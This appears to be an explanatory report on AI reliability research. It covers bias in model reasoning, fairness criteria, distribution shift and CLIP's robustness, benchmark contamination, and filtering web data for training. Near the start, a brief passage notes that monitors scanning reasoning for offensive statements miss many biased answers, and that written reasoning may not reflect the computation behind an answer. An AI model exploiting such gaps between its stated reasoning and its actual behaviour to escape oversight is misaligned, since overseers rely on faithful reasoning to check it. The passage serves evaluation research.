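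In the two Qwen3 models that Ramineni and colleagues analysed in detail, only 0.72% of answers were both wrong and in line with a stereotype. The best predictor of such an answer was overthinking, their term for reasoning that contains repeated second-guessing or returns to the same options more than three times. Openly stereotyped assumptions did not predict biased answers overall, though they did on ambiguous questions. When overthinking occurred with such assumptions or with outside knowledge about the group, the share of biased answers reached 30%.

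A monitor that searches reasoning only for offensive statements would therefore miss many of the biased answers. The results don't show that overthinking causes bias, because a model that assigns two answers almost equal probability could both switch between them repeatedly and choose the wrong one. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

An instruction to avoid bias reduced some errors but increased others. When Ramineni and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to watch for bias and use only the text provided, its error rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.30% to 0.16%. On questions the text did answer, its error rate rose from 11% to 29%, mostly because it still answered "unknown". For example, if the text says that the old man forgot the appointment, "unknown" is the wrong answer to who forgot it. A test with only ambiguous questions would not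 have shown this increase.

### When is an accurate model biased?

A common objection, that calling such findings bias penalises models for accuracy, is partly right. If most nurses are women, a model that expects a nurse to be a woman has learned a fact. As Waters and Honenberger point out, language models rely on asymmetries in how words occur together for their basic functioning, so removing every association between groups and roles would also remove knowledge that users need. But a model can be accurate about a population and still fail at its task, as three examples show.

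If someone asks what share of nurses are women, a model should give the real share, and answering 50% for the sake of balance is wrong. An uneven figure is correct if it matches the workforce. However, training data reflects how often people are mentioned and pictured, which can differ considerably from the real proportions, as the ages of men and women online show. When the two differ, a model that matches its training data will give the wrong share.

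AI-written medical records are a similar case. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared the sex ratio of patients in records written by seven models with the known ratio for each of 20 diseases. Five of the models got the ratio significantly wrong for 17 or 18 of the diseases, so they were biased even when judged by accuracy, the standard the objection defends.

Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". A Turkish sentence that says only that "o" is a doctor leaves the doctor's sex open, and the translation should too. If 70% of doctors are men, a system that always writes "he" is right about 70% of doctors but wrong about every woman. It also adds a claim that the original does not make. A better system would write "they", offer both versions or look for the answer elsewhere in the text. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* describes earlier research in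 which ChatGPT had to replace neutral pronouns with "he" or "she" and tended to make doctors men and nurses women. The instruction forced a choice, so the task was partly responsible for the result.

A model making a hiring recommendation should estimate how well the applicant would do the job. The share of engineers who are men describes who holds the job now, not how likely a woman who applies is to be good at it. A model that confuses the two misjudges that likelihood and makes an unfair recommendation. Training it to predict past hiring decisions is no safer than training it to predict past salaries, since both can reflect employers' prejudices.

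The objection is harder to answer if group membership really helps to predict performance, even after the model has accounted for everything in the application. Using it would then make predictions slightly more accurate on average, but would mark individuals down for other people's records. Whether an employer may do that is a legal and moral question. Correcting the training data may not prevent bias either, since *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can develop new biases as they explore.

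### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even people who agree that a system should treat groups equally may disagree about what should be equal. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B are suited to the job. The tool recommends 80% of the suited applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it recommends from each group are suited.

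| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended and suited | 40 | 16 |
| Recommended but unsuited | 10 | 4 |
| Share of unsuited applicants recommended | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |

A recommendation is equally reliable for both groups, and a suited person has the same chance of getting one. But an unsuited person in group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one in group B, and the overall rates of recommendation also differ. The arithmetic leaves no way to equalise everything. If *p* is the share of suited applicants (the base rate), *t* the share of them that the tool recommends, and *v* the share of its recommendations that are suited, then

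share of unsuited applicants recommended = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the tool recommends no unsuited applicants. Developers can, for example, equalise the errors by giving up equal reliability, but someone has to decide which difference matters least.

The same choice arises with real data. Ramineni and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using 500 records from COMPAS, a US criminal-justice dataset. The gap between African American and white defendants was 0.14 under equal opportunity, which requires the model to identify the same share of actual reoffenders in each group, and 0.28 under equalised odds, which also requires the same rate of false alarms. The base rates are open to dispute too, because records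 of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. A tool could therefore meet any of these criteria on the recorded data and still violate it on the offences people actually committed.

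## Performance when conditions change

A model that does well on every test resembling its training data can still do badly in use if the users, the equipment or the facts have changed. This difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use is called distribution shift. The remedy depends on which part of the data has changed.

### Inputs, answers and the link between them

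Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, distinguish three usual kinds of shift:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but each input keeps its right answer. A system trained on photographs may meet a pencil drawing of a dog, which still shows a dog.
- In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. More of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, with the same symptoms as in summer.
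- In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. A model trained before 2023 may say that the footballer Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami.

A covariate shift does not harm a model that has also learned the right answers for the new inputs, but such inputs are often rare in the training data.

Simple arithmetic can correct a label shift. In the earlier X-ray example, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. If half the patients are ill, a shadow means an 80% chance of disease. At a screening clinic where only 5% are ill, the chance is

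0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

A model that still reports 80% is badly wrong, but anyone who knows the new share of ill patients can adjust its output without retraining it. After a concept shift, however, the model needs new information. More text from before Messi's move would not reveal his new team, though a web search would.

Real changes often combine these kinds. When the hospital in that example started using portable scanners for everyone, the inputs changed because every image now carried the scanner's mark. The link between image and answer also changed. Before the switch, a patient whose image had the mark but no shadow had an 82.6% chance of disease, and afterwards the chance was 20%. Only the link between shadow and disease stayed the same.

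### Effective robustness

A model that scores well under changed conditions may simply be good at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare each model with what one would expect from its normal accuracy. They plot ordinary models' accuracy under the shift against their accuracy on the standard test and fit a line, β. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

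ρ = accuracy under shift − β(normal accuracy)

Suppose that the line predicts 70% under the shift for a model with a normal accuracy of 80%, and 81% for one with 90%.

| | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 81% | −5 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate under the shift, so a developer choosing between them should probably choose B. But model A has a strength that ordinary models lack, and a model that combined it with B's general accuracy would be better than either.

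Effective robustness can be misleading on its own, because a training method may raise it by making the model worse at the normal task. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift compared with the same model trained without the method. On one test using neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people, models trained on deliberately disturbed images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness was negative, and among networks of one common design the training lowered accuracy under the shift by 8.5 points on average.

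Taori and colleagues used 213 test conditions to evaluate 204 models trained to recognise the classes in ImageNet. One test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had earlier collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Models were less accurate on it than on the original test, but their accuracy on the original predicted their new score almost perfectly. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, at best weakly predicted robustness on unedited images from new sources.

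Training on more varied data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts. The most notable of the highly accurate models gained only 1 to 2 points of effective robustness. More data alone was not enough. One network trained on 300 million images gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

### What made CLIP robust

A year later, OpenAI's CLIP far exceeded those gains. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Contrastive training makes the two networks give similar lists of numbers to an image and its own caption, and different lists to an image and other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest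 match.

CLIP's developers had changed many things at once, any of which could have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Earlier studies trained models on random parts of one dataset | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
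| Captions during training | Training on 463,622 ImageNet images, with their original captions or with class labels | Similar robustness, far below CLIP's |
| Phrases used for classification | More than 100 experiments with different phrases and class names | Robustness rose only as accuracy fell |
| Contrastive training | Several contrastive methods, using only ImageNet images | Little or no gain |
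| Source of the images | Training on about 15 million images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site | Clear gain over ImageNet models |

The Flickr experiment also separated the effect of the images from that of the captions. A CLIP model trained on both scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. Fang and colleagues then trained a network on the images alone and taught it class names using labels found by searching the captions, which gave usable labels for 11% of the images. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Captions therefore helped mainly by letting developers use images that nobody had sorted into classes.

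These experiments are strong evidence that the source of the images matters most. They are weaker evidence for Fang and colleagues' claim that the variety of the images is responsible, because Flickr and ImageNet differ in many ways and the experiments did not change variety alone. A web collection might also do well because it already contains images like those in the tests.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

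In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this question using LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. CLIP recognised 35% of the drawings least similar to its training images and up to 69% of those with near-copies in the training data.

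The correlation could arise because common things are both easier to recognise and more likely to have a lookalike on the web. The team therefore changed the training data and trained CLIP again:

1. They removed duplicates from LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test drawing, they measured its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet.
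3. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that, 8.3 million images in all.

Removing the lookalikes lowered CLIP's accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a model with the same normal accuracy. The removal therefore eliminated only about 5 points, or roughly 15%, of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

This rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but many drawings remained in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs. A model could learn from those how drawings represent things and combine that with what it had learned about dogs from photographs.

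Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on most of these labelled images and used the classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. In a dataset from the earlier study, from which lookalikes of images in six tests had been removed, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were renditions.

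The team then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had accepted as photographs. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the mixed collection. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain a loss specific to one style, since randomly removing data does not change effective robustness. The result may understate how much CLIP depends on seeing renditions in training, because the team set the classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted were photographs, which could have left up to about a million others.

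Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, which is too dismissive of what CLIP can do. Recognising a sketch of a dog after seeing sketches of other things is useful whether or not it counts as generalisation. Their conclusion does matter for conditions that the training data did not cover, because a high score on web-like test images is weak evidence of how well a model will perform under those conditions. It also helps to explain Fang and colleagues' result. Varied data makes a model robust at least partly because the data already includes more of the conditions in which the model is later used.

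### Distortions that are rare on the web

A new test for web-trained models needs kinds of images that the web does not already contain. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression damage to photographs, all of which are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are more artificial. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures with similar colours. The other five cut the photograph into bent vertical lines, shift parts of it like a digital glitch, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or divide it into a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels of strength, and the model has to sort each image into one of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat".

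The team offers three kinds of evidence that the images in LAION-C are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C. A search of LAION easily found images with the kinds of distortion used in ImageNet-C. A standard measure of the distance between image collections put LAION and LAION-C about 70 apart, compared with 40 for LAION and ImageNet-C. Models also found the LAION-C images much harder. This last result is weak evidence by itself, because a distortion can also make an image hard by destroying the information needed to recognise it.

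To check this, the researchers gave a large web-trained model further training on images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
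| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Training on the six distortions raised average accuracy on them from 57% to 88%. Most of the images therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, and about 30 points of the original loss came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. This training doesn't show how to make a model robust to new distortions, because it removed the unfamiliarity that the test was meant to measure.

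People find these images difficult too. Nineteen students sorted distorted images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. The best of the 58 models did about as well as the best person on the mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and far better on the other three distortions. When the vertical lines were at their strongest, however, people beat every model. Earlier studies had found that people did much better than models on unfamiliar images.

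The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best of 58 has more chances to do well than the best of 19. The models also made errors on different images from the people. Their agreement was between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap in errors than chance and 1 means complete overlap. A person who finds a few distorted images easy therefore can't assume that a model with the same average accuracy will also recognise them.

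### What counts as unfamiliar?

Drawings were unfamiliar to models trained only on ImageNet because that dataset consists almost entirely of photographs. For a model trained on much of the web, "unfamiliar" can mean several things. The training data may contain no near-copy of an image, or nothing in its style. The image may also combine familiar parts in a new way, such as a known animal and a known style that never occurred together. CLIP did fairly well when trained without lookalikes of the test drawings, but noticeably worse when trained without their style. A claim that a model handles "unfamiliar" images is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what the training data lacked.

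Whether data is unfamiliar also depends on the model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, points out that the older method of adding classes that weren't in the training set no longer works. Web data has no fixed list of classes, so researchers can't verify that a class is absent. Measuring distance in a model's features doesn't require such a list, but the result depends on the network that computes the features. In the LAION-C measurement, that network was itself a CLIP model. When a commercial model's training data is secret, outsiders can only estimate what is new to it.

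A test made of distorted images can also become less informative once it is public. Copies of the images may enter later training data, and developers may train on similar distortions. A rising score may then reflect this training rather than a better ability to handle unexpected conditions.

### Rewording, leaked answers and faulty questions

Language models face similar problems when testers change the wording of a question, as Romanou and colleagues did by adding typing errors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that rephrasing a question or adding irrelevant context can also change the behavior of models that handle images and text, and that current tests rarely vary prompts systematically. A score may fall after rewording because the model misunderstood the new wording, but also because the original questions had leaked into its training data or the rewording made some questions faulty.

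Suppose that a model has to decide whether each of 1,000 messages from patients is urgent. The messages and answers have been on the web for years, and the model has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It judges the other 800 with 70% accuracy, so its score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

Testers now change the names in the messages, add irrelevant remarks and insert typing errors. If none of this affects the model's judgement, the model is not fragile, but its score still falls by 6 points to 70% because the memorised answers no longer help it.

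Now suppose that the changes also made 5% of the messages faulty. For instance, a typing error turned a dose of 10 milligrams into 100, which makes the message urgent, while the answer key still says that it is not. On these messages, the test marks the model wrong whenever it is right and right whenever it is wrong. The score becomes

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%

The total drop is 8 points, although the model understands the new messages exactly as well as the old ones.

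Testers can check whether a drop in accuracy on reworded messages comes from leaked test data, faulty questions or fragility. To rule out leaks, they can write new messages, keep them private and test the model on a plain and a reworded version of each. The model can't have memorised either version, so a leak can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. To find faulty questions, people can answer the reworded messages without seeing the answer key. A drop that remains on new, checked questions is evidence of fragility. If people also lose accuracy on the reworded versions, part of the drop may come from rewording that made the messages hard for anyone to read.

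The image studies include versions of both checks. Taori and colleagues used natural tests whose labels people had reviewed, and they cite evidence that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain why ordinary models lose 12 points on ImageNetV2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed lookalikes from the training data and retrained the model to measure how much they had contributed. Repeating that experiment for every large language model would be too expensive, so private questions are a more practical check.

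Test questions that leak into training data can also hide fragility. A model that has memorised both the usual wording of a question and a popular set of variants will answer all of them correctly but may still fail on an unpublished variant. A small drop in score on a well-known rewording test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same drop on new variants.

### How varied training tasks must be

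General-purpose systems face new kinds of tasks as well as new wordings. Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied how varied the training tasks must be for in-context learning to work on tasks outside the training range.

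They used tasks simple enough to measure the variety exactly. Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, *w*, and the right answer to an input of ten numbers, *x*, is their weighted sum:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives up to 50 inputs, each followed by its answer except the last, and has to supply the missing answer. Each task is defined by a list of ten weights, which can be treated as a vector. These vectors all have the same length, so they lie on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two of them measures how different the tasks are. The team trained models on tasks within a set angle of one fixed direction. This limit ranged from 15° to 180°, and at 180° the tasks cover the whole sphere.

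Models trained on a range of less than about 120° did well only on tasks within or near that range. Models trained on a wider range did about equally well on all tasks, including those in the opposite direction from the centre of their training range. When the researchers added random noise to the answers, the threshold rose to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, the larger training ranges exclude fewer tasks than their angles suggest. A range of 90° contains half of all possible tasks, 120° contains about 94%, and 135° contains more than 99%. The models learned to solve tasks up to 60° away from any they had trained on, but only when the training range covered nearly all possible tasks. This result is therefore weak evidence that a modest sample of tasks is enough.

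The number of training tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even within the trained range. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks within that range but not outside it. To succeed everywhere, models needed many widely spread tasks.

A model that had learned the best predictor for the training tasks would have done worse outside the trained range. That predictor treats every task as one from the range, so for a task outside it, the predictor would at best use the closest task inside. The models that handled the whole sphere could do so because training had not found that predictor. Missing the best predictor made these models more general, whereas in Shah and colleagues' image experiments it left networks with a shortcut.

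Specialisation also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on a narrow range then beat the standard method for fitting weighted sums, because their training had already narrowed down the likely weights. Goddard and colleagues saw similar switches with some more complex mathematical tasks but did not test language. Nobody knows how to measure the angle between language tasks such as writing a contract and explaining a joke, so developers can't use the thresholds to decide how many kinds of task to include.

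Evidence from actual language models is more mixed. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison in which models trained further on a task did better on familiar data than models given examples in the prompt, but worse on unfamiliar data. They also report that, for models that handle images and text, prompt examples become less reliable when they differ from the cases at hand in subject, in how common each answer is, or in which misleading cues they contain.

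## Filtering web data: how it works and when it helps

Varied web data helped make CLIP robust, but language model developers discard most of the web text that crawlers collect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a widely used set of filters on a random sample of Common Crawl, and only 2.1% of the text remained. Much of what such filters remove is menus, advertising and gibberish, but they also remove some of the rare and informal text that a general-purpose system needs.

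### The pipeline, step by step

The filters come from DCLM-Baseline, an open English training set. After a tool has extracted the text from each page, the pipeline has five main steps:

1. **Language detection.** A small classifier estimates how likely a document is to be in English, and the pipeline drops documents that score below a threshold.
2. **Repetition rules.** A program splits each document into lines, paragraphs and short word sequences, then drops it if too many of these repeat one another.
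3. **Stop-word rule.** A document must contain at least two occurrences of very common words from the list "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". A bare price list fails.
4. **Removal of duplicates.** If several documents are copies of one another, the extra copies go.
5. **Quality classifier.** A second classifier scores what is left, and only the highest-scoring documents stay.

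| Filters applied to the sample | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Language detection alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rules alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| These three and similar rules together | 13% |
| The same, plus removal of duplicates and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

If the first three filters worked independently, they would keep 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or about 6% of the text. The actual figure is 13%, even with further rules added, so the filters must often remove the same documents. A page in Polish, for example, fails both the language test and the stop-word rule. The last two steps keep about 16% of the text that reaches them, but Mohri and colleagues give no separate figure for duplicates. The pipeline keeps an even smaller share of the full crawl, 1.6% (3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens). That may be partly because a small random sample contains fewer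 copies of the same page.

Removing duplicates, unlike the other steps, doesn't depend on a document's quality. It changes how much each text counts in the average loss. A text that appears on a thousand websites counts once instead of a thousand times, whether it is a licence notice or an article about a village.

### What a quality classifier measures

To build a quality classifier, developers choose a small "good set" of documents they trust, such as Wikipedia articles or well-written answers to questions. They train the classifier to distinguish these from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that it rates most likely to belong to the good set. It would be natural to assume that these are the pages most like the good set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is wrong. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of documents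 from both sources, gives each document the score

score = *p*_HQ / (*p*_HQ + *p*_LQ)

Here *p*_HQ is the document's density in the good set, which measures how common such documents are there, and *p*_LQ is its density on the web. Suppose a plain news report has densities of 4 and 8, and a worked physics problem has densities of 1 and 0.5. The news report scores 4/12 = 0.33 and the physics problem scores 1/1.5 = 0.67. A filter that can keep only one of them keeps the physics problem, although the news report's density in the good set is four times as high. The score depends only on the ratio of the densities, so a document can score well because it is rare on the web.

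Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several good sets and at several levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But for every good set except the science questions, the models' loss on the good set fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of the good sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

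To find out why, the team divided one good set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. So the classifier in effect filters the good set too, favouring the documents least like ordinary web pages. Those documents also resembled the test questions most, which explains how test scores could rise while the models got worse at predicting the good set as a whole.

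In a further experiment, the team took the top 20% of web text from one filter as a new, much larger good set. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. The team also used the set to build a classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text ranked by that classifier scored 53.8%. The team concludes that filtered web text can be better than the good set. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because this good set was also filtered web text. The experiment compares a strict filter with a looser one, and doesn't show how either would do against an equally large library of carefully edited writing.

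A quality classifier can also learn shortcuts. One of the good sets, OpenOrca, is a collection of instructions and answers. Its texts are shorter than those in the web pool, and its classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove the shortcut. It disappeared only when the team trained the classifier on equally short web pages.

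Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter standard of quality. One dataset is cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts even the second better than a model trained on the second does. When the team scrambled the words in some documents, datasets with fewer scrambled documents mostly met this standard against those with more. Datasets ranked by a quality classifier showed no such order. The classifier's score therefore seems to measure similarity in style and subject to certain tests more than general quality. No single good set gave the best results on every test.

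### When the good data runs out

A filtered dataset is smaller, so a model trained on it for long enough sees the same examples repeatedly. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using CLIP models and a pool of 128 million captioned images. A popular filter keeps the 10% of images whose captions fit them best. After 128 million training examples, models trained on the filtered images scored 7.5 points higher than models trained on the whole pool, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, models trained on the whole pool did better. By then, each filtered image had been seen about 35 times, and each image in the full pool about 3.5 times.

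The team describes learning by a formula in which the error falls with the number of examples *n*:

error = *a* × *n*^*b* + *d*

The exponent *b* is negative, and is further below zero for more useful data. Repetition moves it towards zero, so that after *k* repeats it is

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ)

Suppose τ is 10 and the exponent for filtered images starts at twice the exponent for unfiltered ones. After ten repeats, the filtered images are only as useful as unfiltered images the model has never seen. How strictly to filter therefore depends on how long the model trains. In the experiments, keeping the top 10–20% of images worked best for 32 million training examples, and keeping the top 40% worked best for 640 million.

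Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of computation and how strictly text should be filtered. This is probably not a contradiction, because they chose their settings so that no model had to repeat data.

### Does a large model need filters at all?

Mohri and colleagues asked which data would give the lowest loss with unlimited computation. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from pre-2023 web crawls, which contain little AI-written text, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured the loss on three collections of fairly clean text: filtered web pages, educational web pages and AI-written textbook-style articles.

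On the smallest sample, the team compared the unfiltered text with the five filtered versions in the table above. The smallest model did worse with unfiltered text than with any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training, and showed no sign of catching up. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with unfiltered text than with all five filters once they had trained long enough, and larger models reached that point earlier. Unfiltered text went from being the worst choice with little computation to the best with the most computation. The team concludes that, with enough computation, "the best data filter is no data filter".

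The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens of this sample, far too few for a large model, so the team gave that filter a larger sample of 100 million tokens, more than the 13% version contained. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

The crossing point also depends on the amount of text. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat the best result from the version filtered to 13%. It needed about three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and about ten over one of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model crossed over on the smallest sample but apparently never would on the largest.

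From these crossing points, the team projected how much training computation it would take for the whole 240-trillion-token crawl to outperform its filtered 13% version. Two estimates, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the data, both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the team's figure for the largest training runs, 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

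The projection is a long extrapolation, since the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. It also covers only the 13% version, not the stricter filter that keeps 2.1%. The two estimates agree, but they rest on the same crossing points, some of which the team extrapolated from shorter runs. Mohri and colleagues also note that they did not test post-training, changes in the mix of data during training, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They add that their small samples contained few duplicates and that newer crawls contain more AI-written text. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is scarce, as it currently is everywhere.

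The experiments measured loss and performance on a few simple question tests, but not bias or fragility. The three text collections used to measure loss are also much tidier than the web, so loss would barely improve if unfiltered text made a model better at understanding dialect, forum posts or misspelled questions. It also would not show whether the same text had taught the model more stereotypes.

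### Two studies in favour of strict filters

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for German. From 496 million web documents, they selected the roughly 5% that were coherent, informative and educational, a core of 28 billion tokens. They trained one model on 3.6 passes over this core and another on a single pass over 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen documents. With 350 million parameters, the model trained on the core averaged 39.2 over six tests, and the other averaged 34.4. With a billion parameters, the gap was slightly larger, at 5.1 points. The model trained on the core still led when training was doubled to 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes.

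A poor filter can be worse than none. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model on another team's strictly filtered German dataset, repeating the data almost five times, and it scored 33.1, lower than a model trained on random documents. They attribute the low score to the weaker models that the other team used to judge quality.

Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, tested a way to use a large language model as the judge with less computation. Their method sorts documents by meaning into a tree of ever smaller groups. The language model grades up to 100 sampled passages from a group on a scale from 0 to 5. With one of their two sets of instructions, the method keeps the whole group if the average grade is at least 3, discards it if the average is at most 1, and otherwise splits it and grades the parts. The language model read less than 10% of the passages.

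Filtering this way improved the test scores of models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters by 1–5% in relative terms. The comparison data, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues call unfiltered, came from three existing datasets, at least two of which had already been extensively filtered. Their results therefore show the benefit of a second filter. The method also puts rare material at risk, because it can discard a good document along with the poor ones around it.

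The table compares how often the models in these studies went through their data.

| Data and length of training | Passes over filtered data | Passes over unfiltered data | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned images, 128 million examples | 10 | 1 | Filtered |
| Captioned images, over 450 million examples | Over 35 | Over 3.5 | Unfiltered |
| German text, 200 billion tokens | 7 | About 0.5 | Filtered |
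| FineWeb (English), 172 billion tokens | 1 | 0.04 | Filtered |
| English sample of 670 million tokens, billion-parameter model | Best of any number | Over 1 | Unfiltered |
| English sample of 10 billion tokens, billion-parameter model | Best of any number | Over 10 | Unfiltered |

Strict filters worked better where models made at most one pass over the unfiltered data. A developer who can train on only a small part of the pool should pick the best part. Unfiltered data worked better only where models trained on all of it, often several times. The results are therefore compatible, and they favour filtering for the largest English models, which can't yet make many passes over the whole crawl. The case for looser filters is stronger for languages with much less text than German, where developers run out of good documents sooner, but none of these studies tested such a language.

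### Junk that does little harm and falsehoods that do

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to their smallest sample, either random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters or more web documents with their words shuffled. Both kinds raised the loss of small models, but the increase shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with extra shuffled text eventually did better than the model trained on the sample alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the sample. The team expected that model to catch up too.

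Shuffled text can help because it still contains information. In a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still occur together. Small models may do worse because they can't easily keep shuffled and normal text apart. Consistent with this, the advantage disappeared for the first word of a document, where a model can't know which kind of text will follow. Similarly, the team proves that junk does no harm to a simple linear model if each kind of data has separate inputs and the model has enough capacity for all of them. The junk biographies used by Allen-Zhu and Li were harder to separate from useful text, and they competed for limited capacity.

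False statements are different. Mohri and colleagues expect models to learn them if they read them often enough, as in the Copenhagen example. In a simplified model of learning, they prove that a filter helps with a question only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Suppose that 70% of the pages on a question are right, and a filter keeps 20% of the right pages and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of right pages rises to

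0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 82%

If the filter keeps 10% of both, the share stays at 70% and the developer has lost nine-tenths of the pages for nothing.

Actual quality filters may resemble this second case. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups. A classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and popular web pages cannot easily distinguish a fluent false article from a fluent true one. Newer filters that use a language model to rate text might do better, but the studies above did not test this.

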